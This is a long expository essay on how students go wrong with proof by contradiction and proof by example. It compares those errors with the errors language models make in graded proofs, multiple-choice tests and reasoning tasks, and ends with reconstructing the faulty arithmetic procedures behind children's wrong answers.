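Students find it difficult to negate statements even outside a proof. In their review *A Hypothesis Framework for Students’ Difficulties with Proof By Contradiction*, Quarfoot and Rabin (2021) describe an earlier test in which 156 undergraduates were asked to negate seven statements. On most problems, roughly 30% to 70% succeeded.

Another misuse is to blame the assumption for a contradiction caused by a slip. If a student assumes not-B, makes an algebra mistake ten lines later and arrives at 0 = 1, the contradiction gives no information about whether B is true.

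Sometimes the contradiction doesn't depend on the assumption. If a student proving that A implies B reaches 0 = 1 without using not-B, the same steps would also refute B, so either the proof contains a mistake or A is impossible. In a harmless version, the student assumes not-B, proves B directly without using that assumption, and then points out that B contradicts not-B. This proof is correct, but its first and last lines are unnecessary.

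Students also confuse proof by contradiction with proof of the contrapositive. The contrapositive of "if A then B" is "if not-B then not-A", which is logically equivalent. To prove it, you start from not-B alone and work towards not-A, whereas a proof by contradiction starts from both A and not-B. The proof about even squares is really a proof of the contrapositive, because it uses the assumption that n² is even only in the last line. Quarfoot and Rabin cite a study of 172 trainee teachers in which 36% correctly identified a proof by contradiction and 37% called it a proof of the contrapositive.

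Confusing the assumptions of proof by contradiction and proof by contrapositive causes errors, even though confusing their names does not. In one of Rabin and Quarfoot's exam problems, x and y are positive, and students must prove that x/(x + 2y) or y/(y + 2x) is at least 1/3. To prove this by contradiction, students can assume that x and y are positive and that both fractions are below 1/3. Multiplying out the inequalities then gives x < y and y < x, which are contradictory. Some students instead tried to prove the contrapositive, that if both fractions are below 1/3, then x and y are not both positive. They multiplied out the inequalities in the same way, but that step is valid only if the denominators are positive, and they were no longer assuming that x and y are positive.

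### A false proof about prime numbers

A wrong negation can be enough to "prove" something false. Take the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every positive whole number n. Here is a proof by contradiction:

> Suppose the claim is false. Then n² + n + 41 is never prime. But n = 1 gives 43, which is prime. This is a contradiction, so the claim is true.

The claim is false, because n = 40 gives 1681, which is 41². The mistake is in the second sentence. If the claim is false, at least one value of n gives a number that isn't prime, and the 43 from n = 1 doesn't contradict that. A longer list of primes wouldn't contradict it either. The formula gives a prime for every n from 1 to 39, so a reader who tests the conclusion on a few small numbers will find nothing wrong with it. The rest of the argument is valid, since 43 would be a contradiction if the formula never gave a prime.

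On the inequality problem, Rabin and Quarfoot saw students assume that both fractions were below 1/3 without saying whether they meant for all x and y or only for some. The students then picked values for which the assumption fails and called the result a contradiction. With x = y = 1, for instance, both fractions equal 1/3. Rabin and Quarfoot call this a version of "proof by example", and they found it in other problems too. The theorem about the fractions is true, so checking only the students' conclusion would not reveal the mistake.

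### Why slips are hard to spot

In a direct proof, you know which statement you are trying to reach. A slip usually leads you to a different one, so you go back and look for the mistake. A proof by contradiction can end at any false statement, so a slip that produces one can seem to complete the proof. You also can't treat a strange intermediate result as a sign of a slip, because a false assumption should produce strange results.

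In one of Rabin and Quarfoot's homework problems, students had to prove that no positive whole numbers m and n satisfy 7/17 = 1/m + 1/n. Adding the two fractions gives 7/17 = (m + n)/(mn). In 24 of the 64 solutions, the student concluded that m + n = 7 and mn = 17. No whole numbers satisfy both equations, so the student had an apparent contradiction and stopped. But equal fractions don't need to have the same numerators and denominators, as 1/2 and 2/4 show.

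Only eight solutions were correct. One approach is to rewrite 1/m + 1/n = 7/17 as 7mn = 17(m + n), so 17 must divide m or n. Say it divides m. Then 1/m is at most 1/17, so 1/n is at least 6/17 and n must be 1 or 2. But then 1/n is at least 1/2, which is larger than 7/17.

The students' faulty rule is precise enough to count as a mal-rule, and it gives a false result for other numbers. For 2/3 it requires m + n = 2 and mn = 3, which is also impossible, so a student using the rule would conclude that 2/3 isn't the sum of two such fractions, even though 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3. The conclusion about 7/17 happens to be true, so only someone who checks the step itself will find the mistake.

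Students can also make different mistakes depending on the result they want. One student rearranged the same equation into m = 17n/(7n − 17) and claimed a contradiction because a whole number can't equal a fraction, although it can whenever the denominator divides the numerator. In another problem, about whether a function reaches every odd number, students needed n = (k·2^m − 1)/3 to be a whole number and assumed that it would be. Rabin and Quarfoot compare this to confirmation bias. A researcher could look for the same pattern in a model by using one expression in two problems, one where a whole number completes the proof and one where a contradiction does.

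### What makes the method hard for students

Mathematics educators widely believe that students find proof by contradiction harder than direct proof. Quarfoot and Rabin reviewed 60 works and found 16 hypotheses about why, which they sorted into three groups. Operational hypotheses concern the work of writing the proof, such as negating a statement or recognising a contradiction. Affective hypotheses concern how students feel about the method, including discomfort with reasoning about things that can't exist. Foundational hypotheses concern the logic that makes the method valid.

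They also rated the evidence for the hypotheses. Seven, including difficulty with negation and confusion with the contrapositive, had support from at least three studies that agreed. Another seven had not been tested in any empirical research on students. One of the best-known papers in the field, from 1985, proposed that students feel strain from reasoning within a "false world" throughout the proof, but its author described the idea as speculation.

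Rabin and Quarfoot tested some of these hypotheses in a classroom study of written work by 72 students in a ten-week introduction to proof, which one of the two researchers taught. They also interviewed six of the students. The clearest explanation for the students' errors, which the review had listed as unstudied, was that they used the wrong piece of mathematical knowledge, about fractions, divisibility or inequalities, at the wrong moment. They made the same errors in direct proofs.

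Students had less trouble with the logic of proof by contradiction than the literature suggests. None of the six interviewed students was uneasy about reasoning from a false assumption. In a geometry problem about a triangle that can't exist, 49 of 61 students gave a correct solution, and most of them drew the impossible triangle. Students also learned the standard pattern. On the midterm, 28 of 65 correctly proved that √(2/5) is irrational, and on the final, 47 of 58 correctly proved that √(5/7) is irrational.

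The inequality problem was the only one on which many students used direct proof and many used contradiction. Of the 25 direct proofs, 13 were correct, as were 17 of the 27 proofs by contradiction. This is a poor comparison, since the students chose their own method, but it gives no sign that contradiction was harder.

These students had already passed university calculus, and younger students may well struggle more with the logic. The review cites a 1979 dissertation in which 60% of a sample of Canadian high school students would not reason from a false hypothesis. The 24 matching errors in the 7/17 problem may not be independent. Rabin and Quarfoot later learned that a tutoring website had received questions about the problem that week, and that all three of the site's "expert solutions" were wrong, one of them with the same fraction mistake. A language model trained on web pages could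 learn the error from a source like this without having a broader problem with fractions.

Rabin and Quarfoot doubt that their students believed that equal fractions must look the same. They expect the students could have given a counterexample if asked. As in the account of Smith and colleagues, the students' rule works elsewhere. Matching the numerators and denominators of equal fractions is correct when both fractions are in lowest terms, but the students applied the rule to (m + n)/(mn), which might not be in lowest terms.

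### Proof by example

The false proof about primes used a single example to support a claim about every number. Students often make the same error without using proof by contradiction. Stavrou (2014), in *Common Errors and Misconceptions in Mathematical Proving by Education Undergraduates*, examined the homework of 97 university students who were training to teach mathematics. The most common error was using specific examples to prove a general statement. One student, asked to show that if a divides b and b divides c, then a divides c, wrote that 2 divides 4, 4 divides 8 and 2 divides 8, "so it is true".

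The second most common error was assuming the conclusion. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, one student began with "If x+y is even" and concluded that x + y is even. The third was proving only one direction of an "if and only if" statement, and the fourth was misusing definitions. Stavrou ranked these errors but gave no counts, so it isn't clear how much more common proof by example was than the others.

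Stavrou then told 91 new students about the four errors before they did their homework, but didn't explain what to do instead. They left more questions blank than the earlier group, especially questions where that group had relied on examples or assumed the conclusion. Many wrote that they didn't know how to start, and students who found a valid proof often added unnecessary examples to it.

A student who stops offering examples as proof after a simple warning may never have believed that examples were enough. Stavrou suggests that the first group might have known their proofs were invalid but hoped for partial marks. If so, they were guessing what the teacher would accept, like the children who calculated the captain's age.

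### Graded proofs from language models

Two research groups published detailed gradings of models' proofs in 2025. The error rates they reported are out of date, since AI systems have since proved major open conjectures, some with proofs that a computer checked line by line. The kinds of error they found are still worth comparing with students' errors.

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test*, gave ten reasoning models 200 proof problems, from middle school to university level. Each model attempted each problem once. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the ten models, also graded every proof and sorted any errors into ten categories or "Others". The models' scores ranged from 14% to 59.5%. Of the 2,000 proofs, 582 passed and 1,418 had at least one error.

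Four categories accounted for most of the errors, and they were much the same for every model:

- Logic Violation: a step that breaks a rule of logic or algebra.
- Hidden Assumption: a theorem or operation used without checking that its conditions hold.
- Vague Argument: an appeal to intuition or to what is "obvious".
- Incomplete Proof: a proof with an essential part missing.

These results depend heavily on the grader. With a more lenient model in place of Gemini, one DeepSeek model's score rose from 37% to 65.5%. People who regraded 240 of the proofs mostly agreed with Gemini on which ones passed (a correlation of 0.88), but that figure doesn't cover the choice of error category. Gemini also tended to mark proofs incomplete for using a standard theorem without proving it, which probably inflated one of the four main categories.

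Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues (2025), in *Brains vs. Bytes*, used human graders instead. The seven graders were former national olympiad medallists or had, or were working towards, a relevant PhD. They assessed five models on 455 problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The best model, from DeepSeek, got 3.8% of the proofs fully right. It gave the correct final answer to 63.2% of the problems that had one, but none of those solutions was fully correct.

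The graders used six categories, which they called fallacies. Inventing Wrong Facts was the most common in four of the five models, and Proposal Without Verification was generally second. In the latter, a model states a method or claim without justifying it, often with a phrase like "It is easy to show that...". The other four were Proof by Example, Begging the Question, Solution by Trial-and-Error and Calculation Mistakes. Calculation Mistakes are the closest to slips, which experts also make. Mahdavi and colleagues make one in their own example of a calculation mistake, where they give 27 as the upper bound for the product of three positive numbers that add up to 6. The correct bound is 8.

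### How the categories match students' errors

Most of the common student errors have a counterpart in at least one of the two schemes:

| Student error | Guo and colleagues | Mahdavi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Proving by example | Over Generalization | Proof by Example |
| Assuming the conclusion | Circular Reasoning | Begging the Question |
| Proving half of an "if and only if" | Transformation Error or Incomplete Proof | No category |
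| Misusing a definition or rule | Logic Violation or Hidden Assumption | Inventing Wrong Facts |
| Claiming a false contradiction | No category | No category |

Models sometimes try to prove general claims by example. In one olympiad problem about a labyrinth with n walls, a model found answers of 2, 3 and 4 for one, two and three walls, then declared that the answer is always n + 1. Mahdavi and colleagues found this fallacy more often in problems with a final answer, where a pattern in small cases can be enough to guess it. Proof by example was first on Stavrou's list of student errors, but it wasn't the most common error in either study of models. Because the students had routine homework and the models had olympiad questions, this is weak evidence about whether models and students differ.

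Some "invented" facts also look like a student's overextended rule. In one problem, each of several blocks weighs at least 1, and a model stated that the total weights of any two different selections must differ by at least 1. Adding a block does increase the total by at least 1, but swapping a block of weight 1 for one of weight 1.5 changes it by only 0.5. A grader who sees only the label "invented" can't tell this kind of error from a made-up theorem.

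The labels can also make a familiar student error hard to recognize. Mahdavi and colleagues give an example of Begging the Question in which a model had to show that every polynomial with certain symmetries depends only on one particular expression. The model checked that the expression has those symmetries and declared the proof complete. This proves only the converse, that any polynomial depending only on the expression has the symmetries. Students make the same error when they prove the wrong half of an "if and only if" statement.

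Neither scheme has a category for misused contradiction, so the published results can't show how often models make this mistake. The false proof about primes could go under Transformation Error, because it replaces a statement with one that isn't equivalent, or under Logic Violation or Over Generalization. Mahdavi and colleagues illustrate Begging the Question with an invented proof that opens "Assume √2 is irrational", when a proof by contradiction should assume that √2 is rational. Rabin and Quarfoot found a similar error among students, some of whom ended their proofs by claiming a contradiction with the statement they were trying to prove.

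Two of Guo and colleagues' examples show models making such mistakes. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro needed to show that a function is zero somewhere between 0 and a. It assumed that the function is never zero and derived that two points, c and d, must be different. It then treated the assumption as refuted, although it hadn't shown that c and d must be the same. The grader classified this as a Logic Violation. The conclusion was still true, as it was for the students who misused fractions.

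In the other example, Gemini derived that a single value was both above and below 1. The contradiction depended on another function always decreasing, which Gemini hadn't proved, so the grader labeled the error a Hidden Assumption. Gemini identified the gap, writing that its "proof by contradiction argument is flawed" and that it was stuck in a loop, then gave the unproved inequality as its final answer.

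To count these mistakes, graders would need to record whether each proof by contradiction negates the claim correctly, whether its final statements conflict, and whether that conflict depends on the assumption. They would also need to include false claims among the problems, because when every claim is true, a proof that rests on a false contradiction still reaches a true conclusion.

Guo and colleagues also tried warning three of the models to check the logic of each step, to avoid vague arguments, or both. Overall scores changed by between −4.5 and +4.5 percentage points, but much of that could be chance because the models attempted each problem only once. Stavrou's warning changed what students wrote but didn't give them a method they lacked, and the same may be true of these prompts.

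### Finding the first wrong step

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) presents ProofGrid, a test with 15 tasks in which models write, check or repair proofs. Most of the proofs are in a small formal language that fits in a short prompt. A program, rather than a human or a model, checks each proof, ignoring minor deviations in form and identifying the first substantive error. Locating that error is especially useful in proof by contradiction, where every step after it may be valid.

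The evaluation covered 24 models released from late 2024 onwards. On one of the easier proof-writing tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 35% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94%. On a harder one, o3 scored 22% and o4-mini scored 6%. Yet o4-mini had scored 99.5% on a well-known competition that asks only for final answers. No model at the time could solve the most difficult tasks.

Rabin and Quarfoot's problems test knowledge of mathematical topics together with the ability to write a proof, while ProofGrid tests proof writing alone. Its statements are either abstract combinations of "and", "or", "not" and "if" or plain equations, so they require no knowledge of topics such as fractions or prime numbers. The students' errors came mainly from mistakes in that kind of knowledge. When a model fails on ProofGrid, the cause must be in planning the proof or carrying out its logic. The logical statements also cannot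 express "for every n", so the wrong negation in the false proof about primes cannot occur. A model could do well on these tasks and still make that mistake in ordinary mathematics.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou also compared the steps in models' proofs with the same models' judgments of those steps in isolation, and found that models often rejected inferences they had used. Rabin and Quarfoot suspected something similar of their students but didn't test it. A model that rejects an inference when asked about it directly doesn't have a stable wrong idea about that rule, so its error isn't a misconception in the strict sense, and testing each rule separately would miss it.

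## Comparing the wrong answers of people and models on the same questions

Multiple-choice tests record which wrong option each student picked, so researchers can compare a model's errors with students' errors question by question. A model may miss the same questions as students, and it may pick the same wrong option when both miss a question. Either kind of agreement can occur without the other, so a study that measures only one can seem to contradict a study that measures the other.

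### Choosing the students' commonest wrong option

Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, compared students with models from the Qwen and Llama families on 3,202 questions with four options each. The models had between 0.5 billion and 72 billion weights. The questions included 807 on mathematics, and the rest covered biology, physics, social sciences, reading comprehension and the humanities. Liu and colleagues kept only questions that at least 50 students had answered and that more than 5% had got wrong. On average, 60.5% of students answered correctly across all subjects, and 58.9% in mathematics.

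The models wrote no working. Instead, the researchers took each model's answer from the probabilities it computed, using two methods:

- **By letter:** The model receives the question and all four options, marked A to D. The researchers compare the probabilities of the four letters as the next token.
- **By text:** The model receives only the question. The researchers compute how probable the full text of each option is as a continuation, averaged over its tokens so that long options have no disadvantage.

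In both cases, the most probable option counts as the model's answer. The letter method is more like the test that students take, because the model sees all the options and can compare them, which the text method doesn't allow. The largest Qwen model missed 435 questions with the letter method and 1,323 with the text method. It therefore made at least 888 of its text-method errors on questions that it got right when it could see the options, so those errors are poor evidence of what the model would get wrong in normal use.

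Liu and colleagues first tested whether the wrong options that more students chose also had higher probabilities in the models. A correlation of 0 would mean no relation, and 1 would mean that the two rose and fell exactly together. For the five models they tabulated, the correlations were 0.28 to 0.37 by letter and 0.13 to 0.18 by text. They also reported Kendall's correlation, which is easier to interpret because it depends only on how often two rankings put a pair of options in the same order. It was 0.30 by letter for the largest Qwen model. This means that in about 65% of pairs of wrong options to the same question, the option that more students chose also had the higher probability in the model, compared with 50% by chance.

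They then looked only at the questions each model missed and counted how often it had chosen the students' commonest wrong option. Random choice among three wrong options would do so 33% of the time. These are the results for six of the models:

| Model | Missed, by letter | Chose commonest wrong option | Missed, by text | Chose commonest wrong option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 1,781 | 51.6% | 2,116 | 39.0% |
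| Llama 1B | 1,887 | 49.2% | 2,079 | 38.7% |
| Llama 8B | 1,259 | 51.4% | 1,684 | 43.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 561 | 58.6% | 1,451 | 42.9% |
| Llama 70B | 747 | 54.2% | 1,352 | 43.7% |
| Qwen 72B | 435 | 59.3% | 1,323 | 42.6% |

Every figure is above 33%, and the letter results are well above it. When corrected for chance as in kappa, they range from 0.24 for Llama 1B to 0.39 for Qwen 72B. A score of 1 would mean that the model always chose the most common wrong option.

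The true agreement may be somewhat higher. If 6% of 50 students got a question wrong, only three students chose a wrong option, and one of them could decide which wrong option was the most common. This noise moves the measured agreement towards 33%.

### The alignment score

Liu and colleagues also defined an alignment score that gives a model partial credit for choosing a less common wrong option. For each question the model missed, they divide the share of students who chose the model's wrong option by the share who chose the most common wrong option, then average the results. In their example, 30% of students choose option B, 20% choose C and 15% choose D. A model scores 1 for wrongly answering B, 0.67 for C and 0.5 for D.

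A model that chose at random among the three wrong options in the example would average (1 + 0.67 + 0.5)/3, or 0.72, so the models' scores of 0.73 to 0.80 by letter indicate less agreement than they appear to. The score can't fall to 0 unless the model picks options that no student chose.

The baseline also changes from question to question. If 20% of students chose each wrong option, every wrong answer would score 1. If 36% chose one and 3% chose each of the others, choosing a wrong option at random would score 0.39 on average. Liu and colleagues don't give the baseline for their set of questions, so their alignment scores are hard to interpret.

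Their text results give a rough estimate of what random choice would score. The smallest Qwen model scored 0.648 and spread its text errors fairly evenly, with 39.0% on the students' most common wrong option, 31.9% on the second and 29.1% on the third. Moving fewer than 6% of its choices away from the most common option would make the spread completely even, and each move could lower the score on that question by at most one point. Random choice on those questions would therefore have scored between 0.59 and 0.65. The letter scores are clearly better than that, but even the highest is only about halfway from random choice to a perfect score.

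### Other reasons for agreement

A model can choose the same wrong option as students without having the same misconception. Question writers design wrong options to catch students, and some are much more plausible than others. Suppose a question has three wrong options and students tend to avoid the least plausible one. A model that also rules out that option and guesses between the other two will choose the students' most common wrong answer more often than the one third expected by chance.

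The options also limit which wrong answers a model can give. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), a data set of students' answers, gives the example of 1/2 + 1/3 with two wrong options: 2/5, which is a familiar mistake, and 1/5, which is harder to explain. A model whose faulty working leads to 1/6 still has to choose one of the listed answers, and if it chooses 2/5, it will seem to have made the students' mistake. Tasks in which the solver has to construct an answer, such as the grid puzzles in the next section, avoid this problem.

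Models may also favour certain letters regardless of the options' content. A preference for C would usually lower agreement with students, because their most common wrong answer is often under another letter. But if students and models both tend to pick the first plausible option, they will agree more often for a reason unrelated to the subject. Researchers could measure these effects by presenting each question several times with the options in different orders. Agreement was much lower with the text method, which uses no letters, but the lack of letters may not be the reason, because the method also hides the other options from the model.

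Agreement seems to rise with model size in the Qwen family, from 51.6% to 59.3%, but Liu and colleagues scored the smallest model on 1,781 errors and the largest on 435. The questions that a strong model still misses may have unusually tempting distractors, which would raise agreement for any model that missed those questions. A fair test of the effect of size would compare the two models only on questions that both miss.

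Liu and colleagues suggest using small models to write distractors, since they can produce many student-like errors with little compute. Their evidence is stronger for this use than for predicting a model's mistakes in mathematics, because three-quarters of the questions come from other subjects. They report no separate results for mathematics, where agreement between models' and students' errors could be higher or lower.

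### Comparisons using only mathematics

Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Take Out Your Calculators*, used 631 multiple-choice questions from the mathematics part of a US national test for grades 4, 8 and 12. They told ten open models to answer as students of various abilities, creating simulated classes of up to 300 students. The simulated class and the real students had the same most common wrong answer on 31% to 47% of the questions, depending on the model.

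Acquaye and colleagues describe these rates as modestly above chance, which they put at 25% for a four-option question. They wrongly count the correct answer as a possible choice. *FoundationalASSIST* uses the right formula, 1/(n − 1) for a question with n options, which gives 33% for four options and 25% for five. By that standard, the weakest models may have done no better than chance. The matches were poorest in algebra, where education researchers have catalogued many mal-rules.

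The simulated classes were much better at predicting how many students would get a question right than which mistakes students would make. Averaging the three best models gave correlations with the real success rates of 0.75 in grade 4, 0.76 in grade 8 and 0.82 in grade 12.

The models in this experiment were imitating students, so their wrong answers weren't spontaneous errors. However, some of the models weaker at mathematics gave the most realistic results. Gemma-2-9B answered 72% of the questions correctly when solving them normally, and its simulated classes matched real success rates better than those of Qwen2.5-32B, which got 93% right. Perhaps some of the errors in the simulations were the weaker model's own. The pattern wasn't consistent, though, since Llama-3-8B got 81% right and imitated students less accurately than either.

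In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 21 models, including GPT-5, answer 1,385 mathematics questions from the SAT, a US college admission test. They ranked the questions by how hard they were for the models, and this ranking had a correlation of 0.39 with difficulty for students. The true relation may be stronger, because the student data divided the questions only into easy, medium and hard.

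On 54.6% of the questions, at least nine in ten models were right, so there were few errors to compare. These included 32.2% of the questions in the third that students found hardest. Of the third that students found easiest, only 1.3% were questions that most models got wrong. For school mathematics of this kind, questions that are easy for students are usually easy for models too, but so are some that students find hard.

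Cherian, Peng and colleagues (2024) found a different result in *Evaluating Large Vision-and-Language Models on Children's Mathematical Olympiads*, using problems from the Kangaroo competition, an international mathematics contest for schoolchildren. They tested GPT-4o and other models of that time on 840 problems, about 69% of which included a picture. For each grade, they correlated children's success on a problem with the model's success. The correlations for three leading models ranged from −0.09 to 0.27.

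They also measured how widely the children's answers were spread over the five options, and found that this spread usually had a slight negative correlation with the models' answers. They concluded that problems which divided the children didn't confuse the models. But if a correct answer counts as 1, as in their other calculations, a negative correlation means that the models were right less often on those problems, which would be weak evidence of shared difficulty.

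*M3Kang* (Torres-Camps, Mitrani Hadida and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with newer models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, and with results from more than 68,000 students aged 10 to 18 in Catalonia. It found no significant correlation between students and models on the 114 problems with student results. Students did better on problems with pictures than on problems with text alone, while the models did worse.

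Pictures may also explain why the models sometimes did better on problems for older students. Torres-Camps and colleagues found that accuracy on text-only problems tended to fall as the level rose, but on problems with pictures, most models did better at higher levels. Problems for younger children often require looking closely at the picture, whereas those for older students include more of the necessary information in the text. A single correlation over all the problems therefore combines the difficulty of the mathematics with the difficulty of interpreting the picture.

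### Errors caused by one word

People and models resemble each other more closely in an experiment on everyday reasoning. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 models short descriptions with a missing word. In one, soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the solver has to say whether the soup gets warmer or colder. People and models chose "warmer", which is correct. When the soup was on the table, both often still chose "warmer", although the stove wouldn't heat it there.

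Wording that should make no difference also affected the answers. When the item on the table was coffee, 79% of people correctly said that it would get colder, but fewer than 1% did when it was stew. In another set of problems, Ali turns around, and the solver has to say whether something that was north of Ali is still north. Both people and models were right more often about a distant city than about a nearby painting.

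Overall, people were right 71% of the time. People in a second group who missed a problem often missed it again when it came up later, so the mistakes weren't just lapses of attention. The model that best matched the human results, gemma-4-12b, was right 61% of the time. Its results had a correlation of 0.89 with people's across 22 groups of problems.

That figure overstates how well the model predicts individual errors. It compares group averages, which hide differences between problems, and Studdiford and Lupyan chose the best match among many models. On a later set of problems that differed only in an irrelevant word, the correlation was 0.40. Each problem had only two options, so everyone who missed it gave the same wrong answer. The experiment therefore shows agreement between people and models about which problems are hard, but it can't show whether they would make the same mistake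 if several were possible.

Some of the human "errors" may also come from a reasonable guess about the question. A reader who assumes that every sentence matters will think that turning on the stove is supposed to affect the soup. The children who calculated the captain's age may have similarly assumed that the numbers they were given mattered.

Studdiford and Lupyan also looked for the source of the resemblance in the models' attention heads, components that carry information from one part of the text to another. Some heads responded mainly to the objects in a problem, such as a painting or a mountain, and others mainly to the relation between them, such as "north of". Switching off the heads that responded to objects reduced the match with people much more than switching off those that responded to relations.

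They conclude that models give human-like answers because they match patterns, and that people probably do the same. The evidence is stronger for models than for people, whose mental processes the experiment couldn't observe. But switching off the object heads also reduced the models' accuracy more, so part of the lost resemblance to human answers could be a result of general damage.

The strongest models resembled people less. DeepSeek-R1 was right 90% of the time and GPT-5.2 87% of the time, because they avoided mistakes that people often made. None of the problems was mathematical, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about errors in mathematics.

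### A reversed order of difficulty

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested much newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon, on tasks that most people find easy. They wrote 315 original tasks, each with four variations, and had four people attempt each original. They then discarded unsuitable tasks and kept 136 originals with three variations each, 544 problems in all. Eighteen models attempted every problem six times.

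People were least accurate on mathematical and algorithmic tasks (76%) and on reasoning and language tasks (77%), and most accurate on visual ones (84%). The order was reversed for models, whose accuracy ranged from 98% on mathematical and algorithmic tasks down to 83% on visual ones. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest tasks for people and among the hardest for the models.

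The human and model percentages come from different sets of tasks, so only the order is comparable. Kelly and colleagues also chose the tasks because at least one of five earlier models had failed them. This could distort the order if, for example, visual tasks that models failed were easier to find. They report that those five models showed the same order on all 315 original tasks. This rules out the difference between the two sets as the explanation, but not the way they chose the tasks.

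We can learn little about misconceptions from the people's mistakes. The people worked without calculators or other tools, and reviewers attributed 244 of the 248 wrong answers to the person rather than to faults in the task. When asked to list the capital letters in a sentence, for instance, three out of four people left one out or added one. This is a slip, since they obviously knew what a capital letter was. The mathematical and algorithmic group also contained little school mathematics. Of its 40 sets of problems in the final test, only eight were about arithmetic or quantities, and the others were tasks such as sorting lists, editing strings of letters and following formatting rules.

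The models' errors don't look like misconceptions either, because a model that failed one variation of a problem was only slightly more likely to fail the other three in the same set. Each of the twelve best models failed just one of the four variations in 61% to 85% of the sets where it made any errors. Many of these errors weren't random slips, because the model failed the same variation in all six attempts. Different models also tended to fail the same variation. In one set about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one, and there were few errors on the other three.

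In an automatic classification, 73% of the wrong answers came from misperceiving a picture, and another 8% came from either answering a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked or accepting a false premise. Ma and colleagues found that models answered the familiar version of their altered reflection problems, and much newer models evidently still make this error, though not often.

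### Why the results differ

How researchers chose their questions explains part of the disagreement between studies. Liu and colleagues used questions that students sometimes missed, with wrong options designed to attract students, and counted only the model's errors, which makes agreement between students and the model more likely. Kelly and colleagues started with tasks that models failed, then removed those that too many people also failed, which makes disagreement between people and models more likely. Neither set is a fair sample of the questions people ask models.

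Liu and colleagues' results are also consistent with people and models missing very different questions. The largest Qwen model missed 14% of the questions, while the average student missed about 40%. Most student errors were therefore on questions that model answered correctly, even though it chose the students' most common wrong option on 59.3% of the questions it missed.

Written working may affect the comparison as much as the choice of questions. Liu and colleagues took answers from probabilities, and Studdiford and Lupyan told the models to reply with only the missing word. Kelly and colleagues let the models reason, and the results changed greatly with the amount of reasoning. At high reasoning effort, Gemini 4 Carbon solved all four variations on four attempts each in 97.5% of the mathematical and algorithmic sets and 69.9% of the visual ones. At low effort, it did so in 55.1% and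 66.8%, so it was worse at the mathematical and algorithmic tasks than at the visual ones, as people were. The opposite order at high effort may therefore arise partly because the models had time to work while the people had only pen and paper.

Stronger models also make fewer of the errors that students make, which lowers any correlation based on which questions people and models miss. It doesn't necessarily lower how often they choose the same wrong option when both are wrong, and in the Qwen family this agreement didn't fall as the models improved. A strong model might therefore make few student-like errors overall, while its remaining errors on ordinary multiple-choice questions are still often the ones students make. Liu and colleagues' models are too old, and their questions too varied, to show whether this is true of current models in mathematics.

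None of these studies compares the wrong answers of current models with those of students on mathematics questions alone. Such a study would need a very large set of questions. A model that got 97% of the 631 national test questions right would make only about 19 errors. If it chose the students' most common wrong option on half of them, the margin of error would be about 22 percentage points, so the result would be compatible with random choice. Repeating the questions wouldn't help much, because a model's errors on the same question aren't independent.

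Lowering the reasoning effort would produce more errors, but they might differ from the errors models make at high effort. Harder questions would be better, provided that enough students had attempted them and the researchers chose them without looking at the models' results. The questions should also let students and models write their own answers, so that a model could make mistakes that the question writers had not anticipated.

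## Reconstructing the rule behind a wrong answer

When people or models write their own answers, researchers can try to reconstruct the procedure behind a wrong one. They make small changes to a program for the correct procedure and keep any version that gives the same wrong answer, as Brown and Burton did for subtraction. Language models have recently made this method practical for much larger sets of errors. Its main weakness is that different programs can give the same wrong answer.

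### From a wrong answer to a program

*Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) describes a student who works out 328 + 917 as 1345 instead of 1245. In the units column, the student adds 8 and 7, writes 5 and carries 1. The tens correctly come to 4 with the carried 1. But the student then adds the same 1 again in the hundreds column and gets 13 instead of 12. An addition program would make the same mistake with only one change, leaving out the step that resets the carry to zero. A child who counts carries on their fingers could make it by forgetting to bend the fingers back.

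We can also use the guess to predict the student's answers to other problems. In 201 + 399, both the units and the tens produce a carry, so a student with this bug will add 2 in the hundreds column and answer 700 instead of 600.

In another of their cases, whenever a column came to ten or more, a student wrote down the carry and forgot the units digit. The teacher spent much of a school year thinking the errors were random. In one word problem, a family had driven 2,975 miles and had 1,828 miles to go. The student correctly decided to add the numbers but answered 3,191 instead of 4,803. The teacher saw only the answer and concluded that the student had trouble with word problems too. Reconstructing the rule showed that the student had understood the problem and gone wrong in the arithmetic.

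### Why one answer can't settle the rule

Suppose a child answers 25 to 52 − 37, when the correct answer is 15. The child may have subtracted the smaller digit from the larger in each column, so 7 − 2 = 5 and 5 − 3 = 2. Or the child may have borrowed ten for the units, so 12 − 7 = 5, but not reduced the 5 in the tens column, so 5 − 3 = 2. The answer could also be a slip by a child who knows how to borrow but forgot to reduce the 5 this time.

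A second problem, 50 − 28, separates the two rules, because taking the smaller digit from the larger gives 38 and borrowing without reducing gives 32. But an answer of 38 wouldn't be enough on its own either. Another bug in the catalogue of Brown and VanLehn is to write down the bottom digit whenever the top digit is 0, and it also gives 38. Only the two answers together distinguish all these rules:

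| Rule | 52 − 37 | 50 − 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct method | 15 | 22 |
| Take the smaller digit from the larger | 25 | 38 |
| Borrow without reducing the next column | 25 | 32 |
| Write the bottom digit when the top digit is 0 | 15 | 38 |

In a subtraction column where the top digit is t and the bottom digit b is larger, taking the smaller from the larger gives b − t, while borrowing gives 10 + t − b. These are equal only when b − t = 5, as with the 2 and 7 in 52 − 37, so problems with that difference are best avoided. Five of the 45 digit pairs that require borrowing differ by 5, so a randomly chosen pair would fail to separate the two rules one time in nine.

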